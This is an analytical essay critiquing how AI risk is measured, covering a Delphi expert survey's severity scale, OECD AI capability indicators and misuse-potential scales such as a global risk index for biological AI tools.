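"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states will release unsafe systems as they race one another.

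Even with mitigations, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks. Three are in the table, and the others are environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Experts expected mitigations to lower the severity of every risk, and the chance of catastrophe fell furthest for some of the risks that had started highest. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether the ratings had more room to fall.

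These figures are averages of what experts believe, and the 10% line is only a reference point. The interval for false information runs from below 10% to well above it, so the count of 18 could easily have been slightly different. The 18 risks also cannot be combined into one overall probability, because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one disaster would count twice. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

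Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That argument depends on what the experts counted as a catastrophe.

### A scale built for single incidents

The ten kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a framework that CSET developed while classifying about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The framework divides harm into tangible kinds, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible kinds, such as discrimination and damage to democratic norms. A third party can verify a tangible harm such as a broken arm, but people often disagree about whether an intangible harm happened.

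CSET's annotators had trouble agreeing on what counted as harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered real distress. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths. The framework had no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left these to future work and noted that research on measuring the severity of intangible harm was still under way.

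Simon Mylius supplied the severity levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads the reports of an incident, lists the harms, and then rates each kind of harm in a separate step. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. These differences were more common where the anchors were descriptions than where they were numbers. The scale was meant to compare harms of the same kind, such as one financial loss with another, and Mylius explicitly did not claim that a given level was equally bad for every kind of harm.

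Saeri and colleagues adapted this scale by asking experts to rate everything that a risk might cause in five years, rather than one reported event as in Mylius's tool. They also combined the ten columns into a single answer using the highest-level rule, which only works if the columns are comparable.

Users of the incident data have mostly kept the ratings for different kinds of harm separate. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 kinds, after its developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 30 severity ratings per incident from the tracker's earlier data, one for each of ten kinds of harm in direct, indirect and inferred form. Software can produce 30 ratings per case, but that many would tire a panel of volunteers,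 which is why the Delphi researchers needed a shortcut.

### The missing level at $50 billion

After the pilot, the researchers changed one threshold, raising the minimum for financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. Testers had thought $10 billion too low compared with the other levels. Estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above that amount, and research on global catastrophes usually sets its threshold at $100 billion or more. The researchers left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, however, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The column for property damage has the same gap.

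Extending level 4, "severe", to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a sixth level. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range of losses, and this change would have widened level 4 to a thousandfold range.

One expert noticed the problem during the study and asked which category to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. An expert who gives such a loss a 15% chance has to assign that 15% to either "severe" or "catastrophic", and the scale gives no basis for choosing between them. The average for false information is only 2.8 percentage points above the 10% line, so such choices could change which side of the line a risk falls on.

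### One event or five years of losses

The survey question covered a five-year period but left unclear whether losses should be added up over it. Suppose three experts all expect AI-assisted fraud to cost $20 billion a year, with no single fraud costing more than $50 million. One who considers the largest single event would answer "substantial". One who considers the worst year would arrive at $20 billion, which falls in the gap. One who adds up all five years would get $100 billion and answer "catastrophic".

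The points have to add up to 100, so the levels must exclude one another. Since a minor fraud and a severe one can both happen in the same five years, experts had to consider either the total harm or the worst event. The highest-level rule seems to favour the worst event, but it refers to several types of harm, not several events.

At least one expert added up the losses over five years. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. (The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written all four.) The comment on cyberattacks adds that attacks involving AI already cost far more than this. Anyone who accepts that claim and adds up the losses should give a catastrophe from cyberattacks a probability close to 100%, even if the yearly losses don't grow. The panel's average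 for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so most of the experts must have doubted the claim or read the scale differently.

The researchers also seem to have had accumulated losses in mind, because they justified raising the threshold by comparing it with damage per year. But if losses accumulate, the new threshold does not solve the problem the pilot revealed. A risk that costs $10 billion a year reaches $50 billion after five years, in the middle of the gap, and one that costs $20 billion a year is on course to count as a catastrophe.

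The choice affects the order of the risks as well as their ratings. Adding up losses raises the rating of frequent harms that each cause a fairly small loss, like fraud, while counting the worst event raises the rating of rare disasters. If experts on fraud tended to add up losses and experts on weapons tended to imagine one attack, their ratings would not be comparable even on the same scale. A few words in the question would prevent this, such as "the total loss over five years, beyond what would have happened without AI".

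### Do the columns match?

Under the rule for the highest level, a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally catastrophic. Comparing them requires putting a money value on a death, which governments routinely do when they decide, for example, how much to spend on safer roads. The table uses an illustrative figure of $10 million per death and treats the scale's "casualties" as deaths.

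| Level | Deaths | Value at $10 million per death | Financial loss at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 | $10 million to $990 million | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, Severe | 100 to 1 million | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $10 trillion | $100 billion or more |

At $10 million per death, the "catastrophic" threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for that level. A disaster that killed 500,000 people would therefore be rated "severe", while a financial loss of $100 billion, equivalent to 10,000 deaths, would be rated "catastrophic".

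A smaller value per death would bring the columns closer together, but no single value makes them match. The bottom of level 3 pairs one death with $1 million, and the bottom of level 4 pairs 100 deaths with $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. The bottom of level 5 pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. The original threshold of $10 billion would have implied $10,000, so raising it after the pilot left a gap in the financial column but reduced the mismatch with the deaths column tenfold.

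The intangible columns may be off in the opposite direction. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, and if a death is valued at $10 million, the harms at level 5 range from the equivalent of 10,000 deaths to the equivalent of 100 million, a factor of 10,000.

The levels are mismatched in other ways too. An authoritarian takeover of one country is level 4 under democratic norms, but if the new rulers build a total surveillance state there, that is level 5 under privacy. The infrastructure column gives no duration, so a power cut that affects two neighbouring countries for an afternoon could count as catastrophic. The financial column describes level 5 as "economic collapse" but puts it at $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Experts who relied on the description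 would therefore expect far worse harm than those who used the figure.

The headline result is that experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 risks, which does not necessarily mean at least a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues give more than a million deaths as their first example of "catastrophic", but under the highest-level rule an expert could give the same answer while expecting $100 billion in losses and no deaths. The published figures do not show how often this happened.

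Saeri and colleagues think such mismatches would be hard to fix without the separate Delphi study they propose. That study could ask people to compare harms directly, for instance by saying how many deaths would be as bad as a year without fair elections in a country of 50 million. The answers would vary widely, but researchers could publish the spread and show how the ranking of risks changes with the answer used.

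An easier improvement would be to ask each expert which column determined the rating. This would take one extra click per risk and show whether a 20% chance of catastrophe referred to deaths, financial losses or the end of democracy.

### AI welfare

AI welfare is the risk that people mistreat AI systems that can suffer or otherwise deserve moral consideration. Experts had to adapt the human and civil rights column for this risk, and that column sets its levels partly by how many people a violation affects. A single AI model can run as millions of simultaneous copies, and the scale does not specify whether to count these copies as one victim or millions.

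The description of the risk also left open who would be harmed. One expert thought current AI systems were very probably incapable of welfare, but expected people who wrongly believed otherwise to make decisions that harm humans. Another thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk amounted to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the total might exceed all the suffering ever caused by factory farming. An expert with this second view puts practically all 100 points on "negligible", and the scale has no way to record that the tiny remaining probability concerns harm far worse than the minimum for level 5.

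Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures for these reasons. Their statement that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes it, but that part of the claim deserves little weight. A future survey could separate harm to AI systems from harm to people who misjudge them, and give the former its own column. The scale also omits animals.

### Harms that build up slowly

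Incident scales work best for harms that happen on a particular day. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's developers warn that their scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. This shows in the tracker's data, where only 24 of the 1,498 incidents analysed in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm. In the Delphi study, that group contains six of the 24 risks, including three of the five that stayed above 10% with mitigations. The panel therefore used incident anchors most heavily for the kind of harm with the fewest incidents to compare with.

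Harm from unemployment is difficult to rate on a scale that counts losses but not gains. One expert called the question about it "severely flawed" and worked through two examples. If AI puts 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year out of work for a year, they lose $10 million, which is already "substantial" on the scale. If it does the same to a million software engineers who each earn $100,000, they lose $100 billion, which is "catastrophic". Yet the engineers might find better jobs afterwards, and everyone else might gain more from cheap software than the engineers lost.

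Other experts rated slow harms by effects they could count. One judged the centralisation of power partly by how much investors would lose if large companies squeezed out promising AI start-ups, and put that loss in the band from $100 million to $10 billion. Such losses are a very different concern from the fear that a few companies could come to dominate politics. Another judged the devaluation of human effort by deaths in crashes involving self-driving features, reasoning that the technology devalues a driver's attention. Both experts followed the scale but rated a marginal part of the risk they had been given.

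The same problem may have affected the ratings of overreliance on AI, which came eighth when experts chose their top three concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. All experts could choose any risk as a top concern, whereas only those who knew about a risk rated its severity, so people may have picked the risks that came to mind. Or experts may care about things that the scale does not measure well. It has no column, for example, for a gradual loss of judgement or skill.

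Anchors for slow harms would need to describe a change over time. For unemployment, level 4 might read "employment among people under 30 falls by five percentage points and has not recovered two years later". This invented anchor specifies the direction, size and duration of the change, and excludes people who quickly find other work.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It assesses the likelihood and impact of each risk. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction, in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and the police.

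Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the register's scenario for an attack on water infrastructure. An attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive malware. The company loses control of its systems, and recovery takes several months. The register rates the impact "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The scenario describes a single attack, so raters don't have to decide whether to add up the harm from five years of attacks.

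On the Delphi scale used by AI researchers, an attack that killed 200 people would be "severe", the second-highest category, and so would one that cost several hundred million pounds. The British government would rate either attack "moderate". Neither label is a mistake, but anyone who compares an AI panel's ratings with a national register has to compare the figures for deaths and costs, not the labels.

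The register's columns for deaths and money are also more consistent with each other, at least at this level. It pairs its upper limit of 200 deaths with a cost of just under £1 billion, or about £5 million per death, fairly close to the illustrative $10 million. It counts deaths and casualties separately, whereas level 3 of the Delphi scale refers only to "casualties", which can include the injured.

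The register's likelihood words should be read as cautiously as its impact words. The register lists the attack on the water company as "highly unlikely", which covers probabilities from 5% to 25%. If that phrase applied over the same five years, the Delphi panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would also be "highly unlikely", although Saeri and colleagues present such a figure as intolerable.

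The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) discussed chronic, or slow-moving, risks in their own section after the main matrix, and the 2025 edition kept that arrangement. An AI panel could similarly use one scale for sudden events such as cyberattacks and another for trends such as unemployment. It would lose the single ranking of all 24 risks, but it would no longer have to measure the centralisation of power by the losses of start-up investors.

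## Scales for what AI systems can do

Severity scales can count deaths or dollars, but ability has no natural unit, so capability scales usually compare AI with people. Each level can specify either the share of people a system outperforms or the tasks it can do, with harder tasks at higher levels. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the most ambitious scales of the second type, its AI Capability Indicators, in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities with five levels each. The OECD developed them after trying a different method for several years, in which experts judged whether AI could pass a test written for adults.

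### Rating AI on a test for adults

The Survey of Adult Skills, or PIAAC, measures how well people handle everyday texts and numbers, such as job advertisements and household budgets. About 250,000 people in 39 countries took it between 2011 and 2018. In 2016 the OECD gathered 11 computer scientists for two days and asked them to judge, with a "yes", "no" or "maybe", whether AI could answer each question. The experts imagined a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test, and nobody ran an actual system. Elliott, in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), concluded from their ratings that only 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

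The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes how the project repeated the exercise in 2021. Eleven experts, six of them from the first panel, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online. They now had five options, from "0% – No, AI cannot do it" to "100% – Yes, AI can do it", as well as "don't know". Each expert then received a sheet comparing their ratings with the group's average, and the panel spent four hours discussing the questions they disagreed on most. The experts could change their ratings afterwards, but none did.

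The five options combined what AI can do with how sure the expert is. An expert who thought AI would get a question right about half the time and one who knew nothing about the relevant research could both choose 50%. The analysts left the 50% answers out of their main results and, in a separate check, counted each as half a "yes".

The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* counts a question as solvable if most experts with a definite view thought AI could answer it. By that measure, AI's literacy score rose from 55% to 80%, which fits the arrival of large language models in 2018. Its numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points, which is hard to believe, since AI had not become worse at arithmetic.

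The 2021 instructions asked the experts to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, but they interpreted this differently. Some imagined a system that could reason about varied problems as flexibly as a person, and gave low ratings. Others imagined a narrow tool built for each question, and gave high ratings. Each group had four or five experts. Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher at the University of Memphis, thought in 2016 that AI could answer 70% of the numeracy questions on which he gave a definite view. In 2021 he thought it could answer only 2%, and explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time.

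The panel was so divided that the majority on an average numeracy question included only 62% of the experts who took a side. OECD analysts warn that a single vote often decided the result. The results also depended on who was on the panel. Among the six experts who took part in both years, the majority view was that AI had improved in numeracy at every level of difficulty.

In 2022 the project tried again with four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning. It gave them a fuller description of the skills and nine example questions, and required them to describe the system they had in mind before rating it. This settled what kind of system they were rating, but their ratings still diverged, this time because they treated the hypothetical year of development differently. Some counted the progress they expected the field to make during that year, while others rated the techniques as they stood.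 All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the numeracy test but soon would.

Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed these studies for the OECD. Across the studies, kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low, even though the experts mostly agreed in discussion about what AI could and could not do. Much of the disagreement therefore came from turning a shared view into numbers.

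Larger panels were impractical. For a study based on a science test for 15-year-olds, the project approached about 190 experts and graduate students, and 33 completed the survey. More than half of the experienced researchers who were offered €800 took part, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Baret and colleagues found that small groups gave similar overall results to large ones, but bringing back even a small group every few years was expensive. The experts also kept justifying their ratings with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The project decided to use benchmark results directly and to rely on expert judgement where no good test existed.

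### Nine abilities, five levels

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the new scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at a scale in their own field. On each scale, level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The builders chose abilities over jobs or tasks because an economy contains tens of thousands of work tasks but only a small number of basic abilities. They also expected human abilities to change so slowly that the scales would outlast any particular benchmark. (They drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the release.)

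The table gives shortened anchors from the scale for language, where researchers have thousands of tests, and from the scale for social interaction, where they have few.

| Level | Language | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, as in a basic web search | Detects that someone is present |
| 2 | "Produces grammatically correct language" | Recognises individuals and applies past experience to recurring problems |
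| 3 | "Reliably interprets and generates correct meanings"; can score essays | Takes turns with others at an intersection |
| 4 | "Appropriately interprets context in communication"; can hold a dialogue | Attracts a waiter's attention; judges when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Captures "style, tone and humour"; learns any language from a small dataset | Learns new social norms; describes a scene from another person's perspective |

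The social examples are easy to picture, which suits scales meant for policymakers, but the text around them is less precise. Emotional exchanges are "basic" at level 3 and emotional understanding is "deep" at level 5, so raters have to decide what counts as deep.

Each level also combines several dimensions. The language scale covers the quality of meaning, the use of speech as well as text, the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and the ability to learn. The social scale has seven dimensions, one of which is whether the system has a body. Such a scale works well if systems progress on all dimensions together. A system that is far ahead on some and behind on others doesn't match any level, so its rating depends on the rule for mixed cases.

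### From evidence to a rating

The OECD rates AI at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably, but its chapters describe this in two ways. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although any one system may lack some of them. *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to have only "most aspects" of the level.

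The difference between the two rules affects the best-known rating. In November 2024 the experts placed large language models such as GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. These models reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along, but they met most of the other requirements, so the experts gave them level 3. An invented set of scores shows how the two rules can give different levels.

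| Dimension of language | Invented level |
|---|---|
| Meaning | 3 |
| Speech and text | 4 |
| Number of languages | 4 |
| Knowledge | 4 |
| Reasoning | 2 |
| Learning | 2 |

This system is at level 2 if it has to reach a level on all six dimensions, and at level 3 if four are enough. Someone who looked only at its knowledge and range of languages would rate it at level 4.

The strength of the evidence varies just as much. For language, the rating comes from comparing the level descriptions with current results on a sample of about half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field. Researchers make the tests for these tasks harder as AI improves, so a test that fits level 3 one year may fit level 4 a few years later.

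Tests and levels were connected more directly for metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning. Questions were taken from three existing benchmarks, the amount of metacognition each demanded was estimated, and language models' performance was compared with those estimates. This approach still needs a pass mark. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly at level 1, 82% at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. It is at level 1 if "reliably" means 90% of the time, level 2 if it means two-thirds, and level 3 if it means half. In PIAAC, people count as proficient at a given difficulty if they have a 67% chance of answering questions of that difficulty correctly. A capability scale could also state an explicit pass mark.

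The vision scale draws on two sets of evidence. The first is a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, only three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. The second is a set of judgements about 32 smaller abilities that make up vision, collected from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and, unusually, ChatGPT. Both sets pointed to level 3 as the highest level with robust performance.

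The social interaction and creativity scales are based on much less evidence. Existing tests of creativity mostly measure how effective and varied the results are, which covers only the lower levels of the scale. For the social interaction scale, its developers compared several well-known systems with the scale, one dimension at a time. They note that people tend to believe a machine is responding to them socially even when it is not, and expert raters may make the same mistake. A level 2 for social interaction is therefore closer to an informed opinion than a level 3 for language, which summarises a large body of test results. The ratings would be easier to interpret if each came with a grade for the strength of its evidence.

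### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's experts finalised their first ratings in November 2024. The table gives the levels and the kind of system that earned each one.

| Ability | Level | Leading systems at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners, which follow explicit logical rules |
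| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models and AI agents |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

These ratings were already out of date when the OECD published them seven months later, because developers had by then released more advanced "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left those models for the next edition and promised an update in early 2026. The OECD also planned to start a monthly survey of AI experts in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

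Neither seems to have appeared on schedule. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was receiving comments in February 2026, still called the indicators a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. In mid-2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new ratings or survey results.

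All nine ratings are 2 or 3, and the OECD explains that this follows indirectly from how it built the scales. It placed developments that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones. A rating of 3 therefore marks roughly where the OECD saw the frontier in 2024. It does not mean that AI had come three-fifths of the way to human ability, or that AI was better at vision than at problem solving.

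The scales also differ on which problems are hard. Large language models often "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. A solution to this appears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and the critical thinking that would help appears at level 5 of the language scale. On the metacognition scale, a system must already evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. An advance that solved hallucination could therefore remove an obstacle to level 3 on one scale and to level 5 on another. The OECD says that future versions may need to harmonise these levels.

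### Average people or experts?

The OECD also lists as a limitation that some of the framework's scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The creativity scale makes both comparisons. Level 4 matches the general population, with a wedding speech as one example, while level 5 requires works "on par with those of world‑class human creators", such as a fashion style that dominates the market. Level 5 for vision means seeing as well as a person does, while level 5 for problem solving covers complex problems across science, law, education and medicine, more than any one person could master. One example of level 5 metacognition is an assistant that has to find a file whose name relates to an eclipse and email it to a colleague, a task many office workers could do.

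The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Most people would score 5 for vision but no more than 4 for creativity, so they would fail this benchmark. It may be a reasonable test of whether AI can do everything that humanity can do, but that is far harder than matching one person.

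The alternative is to write the comparison into the level itself, as *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) does. An "emerging" system, the lowest level of AI, performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

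The meaning of a percentile depends on who is in the comparison group, even though percentiles look more precise than descriptions of example tasks. Suppose that one adult in 20 can program, and that every programmer is better at it than everyone else. A system that matches the median programmer then outperforms 50% of skilled adults and 97.5% of all adults. Morris and colleagues, who compare systems with skilled adults, would call it "competent", but the same thresholds applied to all adults would make it "expert" and nearly "virtuoso".

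A percentile also requires results from people who took the same test. PIAAC has these results, so the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* could translate the 2021 ratings into shares of the population. It estimated that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. There are no comparable data for most of what people do at work. The OECD objects that definitions like "outperforms 100% of humans" are abstract and hard to measure in practice.

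Percentiles are least informative for abilities that nearly everyone shares. One PIAAC question shows packaged bottles and asks how many there are. Almost any adult can count them, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hid many of the bottles from a computer's view. If 98% of adults get such a question right, a system that learns to answer it goes from outperforming nobody to outperforming only 2% of adults, so the percentile would make a useful advance in vision look trivial. A task description works better as an anchor here, because it can specify that the system counts partly hidden objects.

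The two methods could be combined in an anchor such as "writes a wedding speech that guests rate as highly as one by the median adult", which names the task, the judges and the comparison group. Testing it would take more work than asking an expert, but raters would not have to guess which people to compare the AI with. Neither method distinguishes between systems that outperform the best humans, so scales used over several years will need levels above that point.

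### Uneven abilities

No machine in 2024 had all the abilities listed, though a single level for "AI" suggests that one did. The social interaction rating covered GPT-4o, which remembered conversations well but had no body, and AIBO, which had a body but was much worse at solving social problems. For problem solving, the highest-rated systems were old-fashioned symbolic planners. Language models could take in a problem stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could reliably solve. The systems behind the nine ratings ranged from a chatbot to a factory arm, but a policymaker reading down the column might have pictured a single system that was moderately capable at everything.

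An individual system's abilities are uneven too, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". A model may know more facts than any person and still make reasoning mistakes that a child would notice. Morris and colleagues deal with part of the problem by rating narrow and general systems separately. In their assessment, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman at its narrow task. ChatGPT was only "emerging" as a general system because it was competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but not at most. That rating summarised ChatGPT's breadth fairly but didn't show whether it could write an essay.

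Averaging the scores also hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. A system at level 3 on all nine OECD scales has an average of 3, and so does a system at level 5 on four scales, level 1 on another four and level 3 on the last. The first might be a passable household robot, while the second might do outstanding research but be unable to pick up a cup.

For this reason, the OECD compares abilities one by one when it studies jobs. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* examines one teaching task, adapting lessons to students' different needs. It tentatively puts the requirement at level 5 for language, level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings were two, three and two levels lower, respectively. Better language skills alone would not have made AI a substitute for a teacher, though they might have made it a more useful assistant.

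*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, May 2026) extends this approach to other occupations. It compares AI's level on each of the nine abilities with the level each occupation requires, and combines the differences into an index. AI came closest to the requirements of administrative and routine information work, and was furthest from those of jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. Some occupations were most exposed to language systems and others to robots, a difference that a single capability level would have hidden. However, the index can be no more current than the AI ratings it uses, and it treats the steps between levels as equal in size.

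The nine scales are less suited to questions about danger. The OECD designed them to study work and education, and considers them too broad for evaluating specific AI applications. None of them is about finding flaws in software or planning a biological experiment. A system can also be misused without a high average score, because a person can supply whatever it lacks. For example, a model that can't handle laboratory equipment can still explain a procedure to someone who can. This is why AI developers set their danger thresholds for particular abilities rather than for overall capability.

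## Scales for misuse potential

Whether an AI capability is dangerous depends on who uses it, what that person wants to achieve and what they could do without it. If a panel rates "misuse potential" as a single quality, each expert has to guess these details, and two experts can disagree about a tool they both understand. A misuse scale therefore has to describe the user as carefully as the harm.

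### The parts a panel can rate

Suppose an app suggests moves during online chess games, and a panel rates how much it would help someone cheat in a tournament. The raters aren't told who the cheat is. The scale measures the increase in the cheat's chance of winning. Level 1 is an increase of less than 5 percentage points, level 2 is 5 to less than 20, level 3 is 20 to less than 50, and level 4 is 50 or more.

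| Rater | Imagined cheat | Chance without the app | Chance with the app | Increase | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A beginner | 1% | 90% | 89 points | 4 |
| B | A grandmaster | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 2 |

The ratings are two levels apart, although each rater would accept the other's figures. If the question specified "a beginner who has never played in a tournament", both would choose level 4.

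The raters also need to know what to compare the app with. Strong chess programs are already free, so a beginner could cheat with one and have the same 90% chance. The app is at level 4 compared with unaided play, but level 1 compared with a free program. Only the second comparison measures uplift, which is what an AI system adds to the means a person already has. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) reports that the US National Academies write uplift as ΔAI.

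The table gives the parts of misuse potential that a panel can rate, with invented anchors for the chess app.

| Part | Lower-risk anchor | Higher-risk anchor |
|---|---|---|
| User | Only a grandmaster can benefit | A beginner can benefit |
| Uplift | Adds under 5 points, compared with free programs | Adds 50 points or more |
| Availability | Only the developer's staff can use it | Anyone can download it |
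| Maturity | Crashes in most games | Works throughout a tournament |
| Outcome | Winning a club's weekly game | Winning a world championship |

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) reports on a workshop at University College London where participants rated possible crimes on four dimensions: harm, criminal profit, achievability and how hard the crime would be to defeat. The table in this report has no row for the last dimension. It matters because, for example, chess sites look for cheats, so a cheating app that is easy to detect is less of a threat than its strength suggests. A panel must either rate the difficulty of defeating the crime separately or tell raters to allow for it when they estimate the chance of success, but not both.

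More recent frameworks also rate an ability in combination with other factors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its risk tiers on capability, accessibility and consequences together, and treats the tier as dependent on context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. It describes "moderately capable groups" as having hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills and sophisticated facilities. Many raters would picture a much smaller group if they saw only the label.

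*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of users that a panel could adapt. It runs from a novice with a basic scientific education, through someone with master's-level skills and an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory, to a state programme. The levels are easy to recognise, but each combines education with resources, so a lone expert without a laboratory falls between two of them.

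A tool's rating also depends on what other software the user has. A specialised program that only experts can operate looks safe in a beginner's hands, but less so if an AI agent can operate it for them. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that connecting biological design tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also gives particular attention to tools that agents use. A panel should therefore specify the user's other software, or rate the tool once alone and once with an agent.

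Experiments can sometimes replace guesses about uplift. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND experiment that found no statistically significant increase in the viability of attack plans when teams had a language model as well as the internet, compared with the internet alone. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant overall uplift, but there were signs of gains on some subtasks. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. These results apply to the models and users tested, so a panel rating a newer model still has to judge how far they carry over.

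### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It covers specialised programs for biological research rather than chatbots. Zakaria explains that the researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced. They assessed each one's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, then combined the results into a score that put it in one of three bands.

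| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider, case by case |
| Remaining tools | 29 | 51% | None needed immediately |

The 23% rated Red is a share of the tools that the researchers selected for being advanced, not of all 1,131 tools.

Each band specifies a government response, which most risk scales do not. But a composite score can put tools that need different responses in the same band. Suppose two chess apps are each scored from 1 to 4 for strength and availability, and the scores are added. A very strong app that its developer keeps private gets 4 + 1, and a weak one that anyone can download gets 1 + 4. Both total 5, although the strong app needs protection against theft and the weak one needs hardly any attention. Multiplying the scores would not help, because the distances between levels are unknown. Publishing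 the separate ratings beside the colour would let readers tell such cases apart.

Availability also affects what "recommended action" can mean. More than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Zakaria notes that nobody can recall a tool after its release. For these tools, governments may have to act on something other than the tool itself, such as the services and materials a user would need next.

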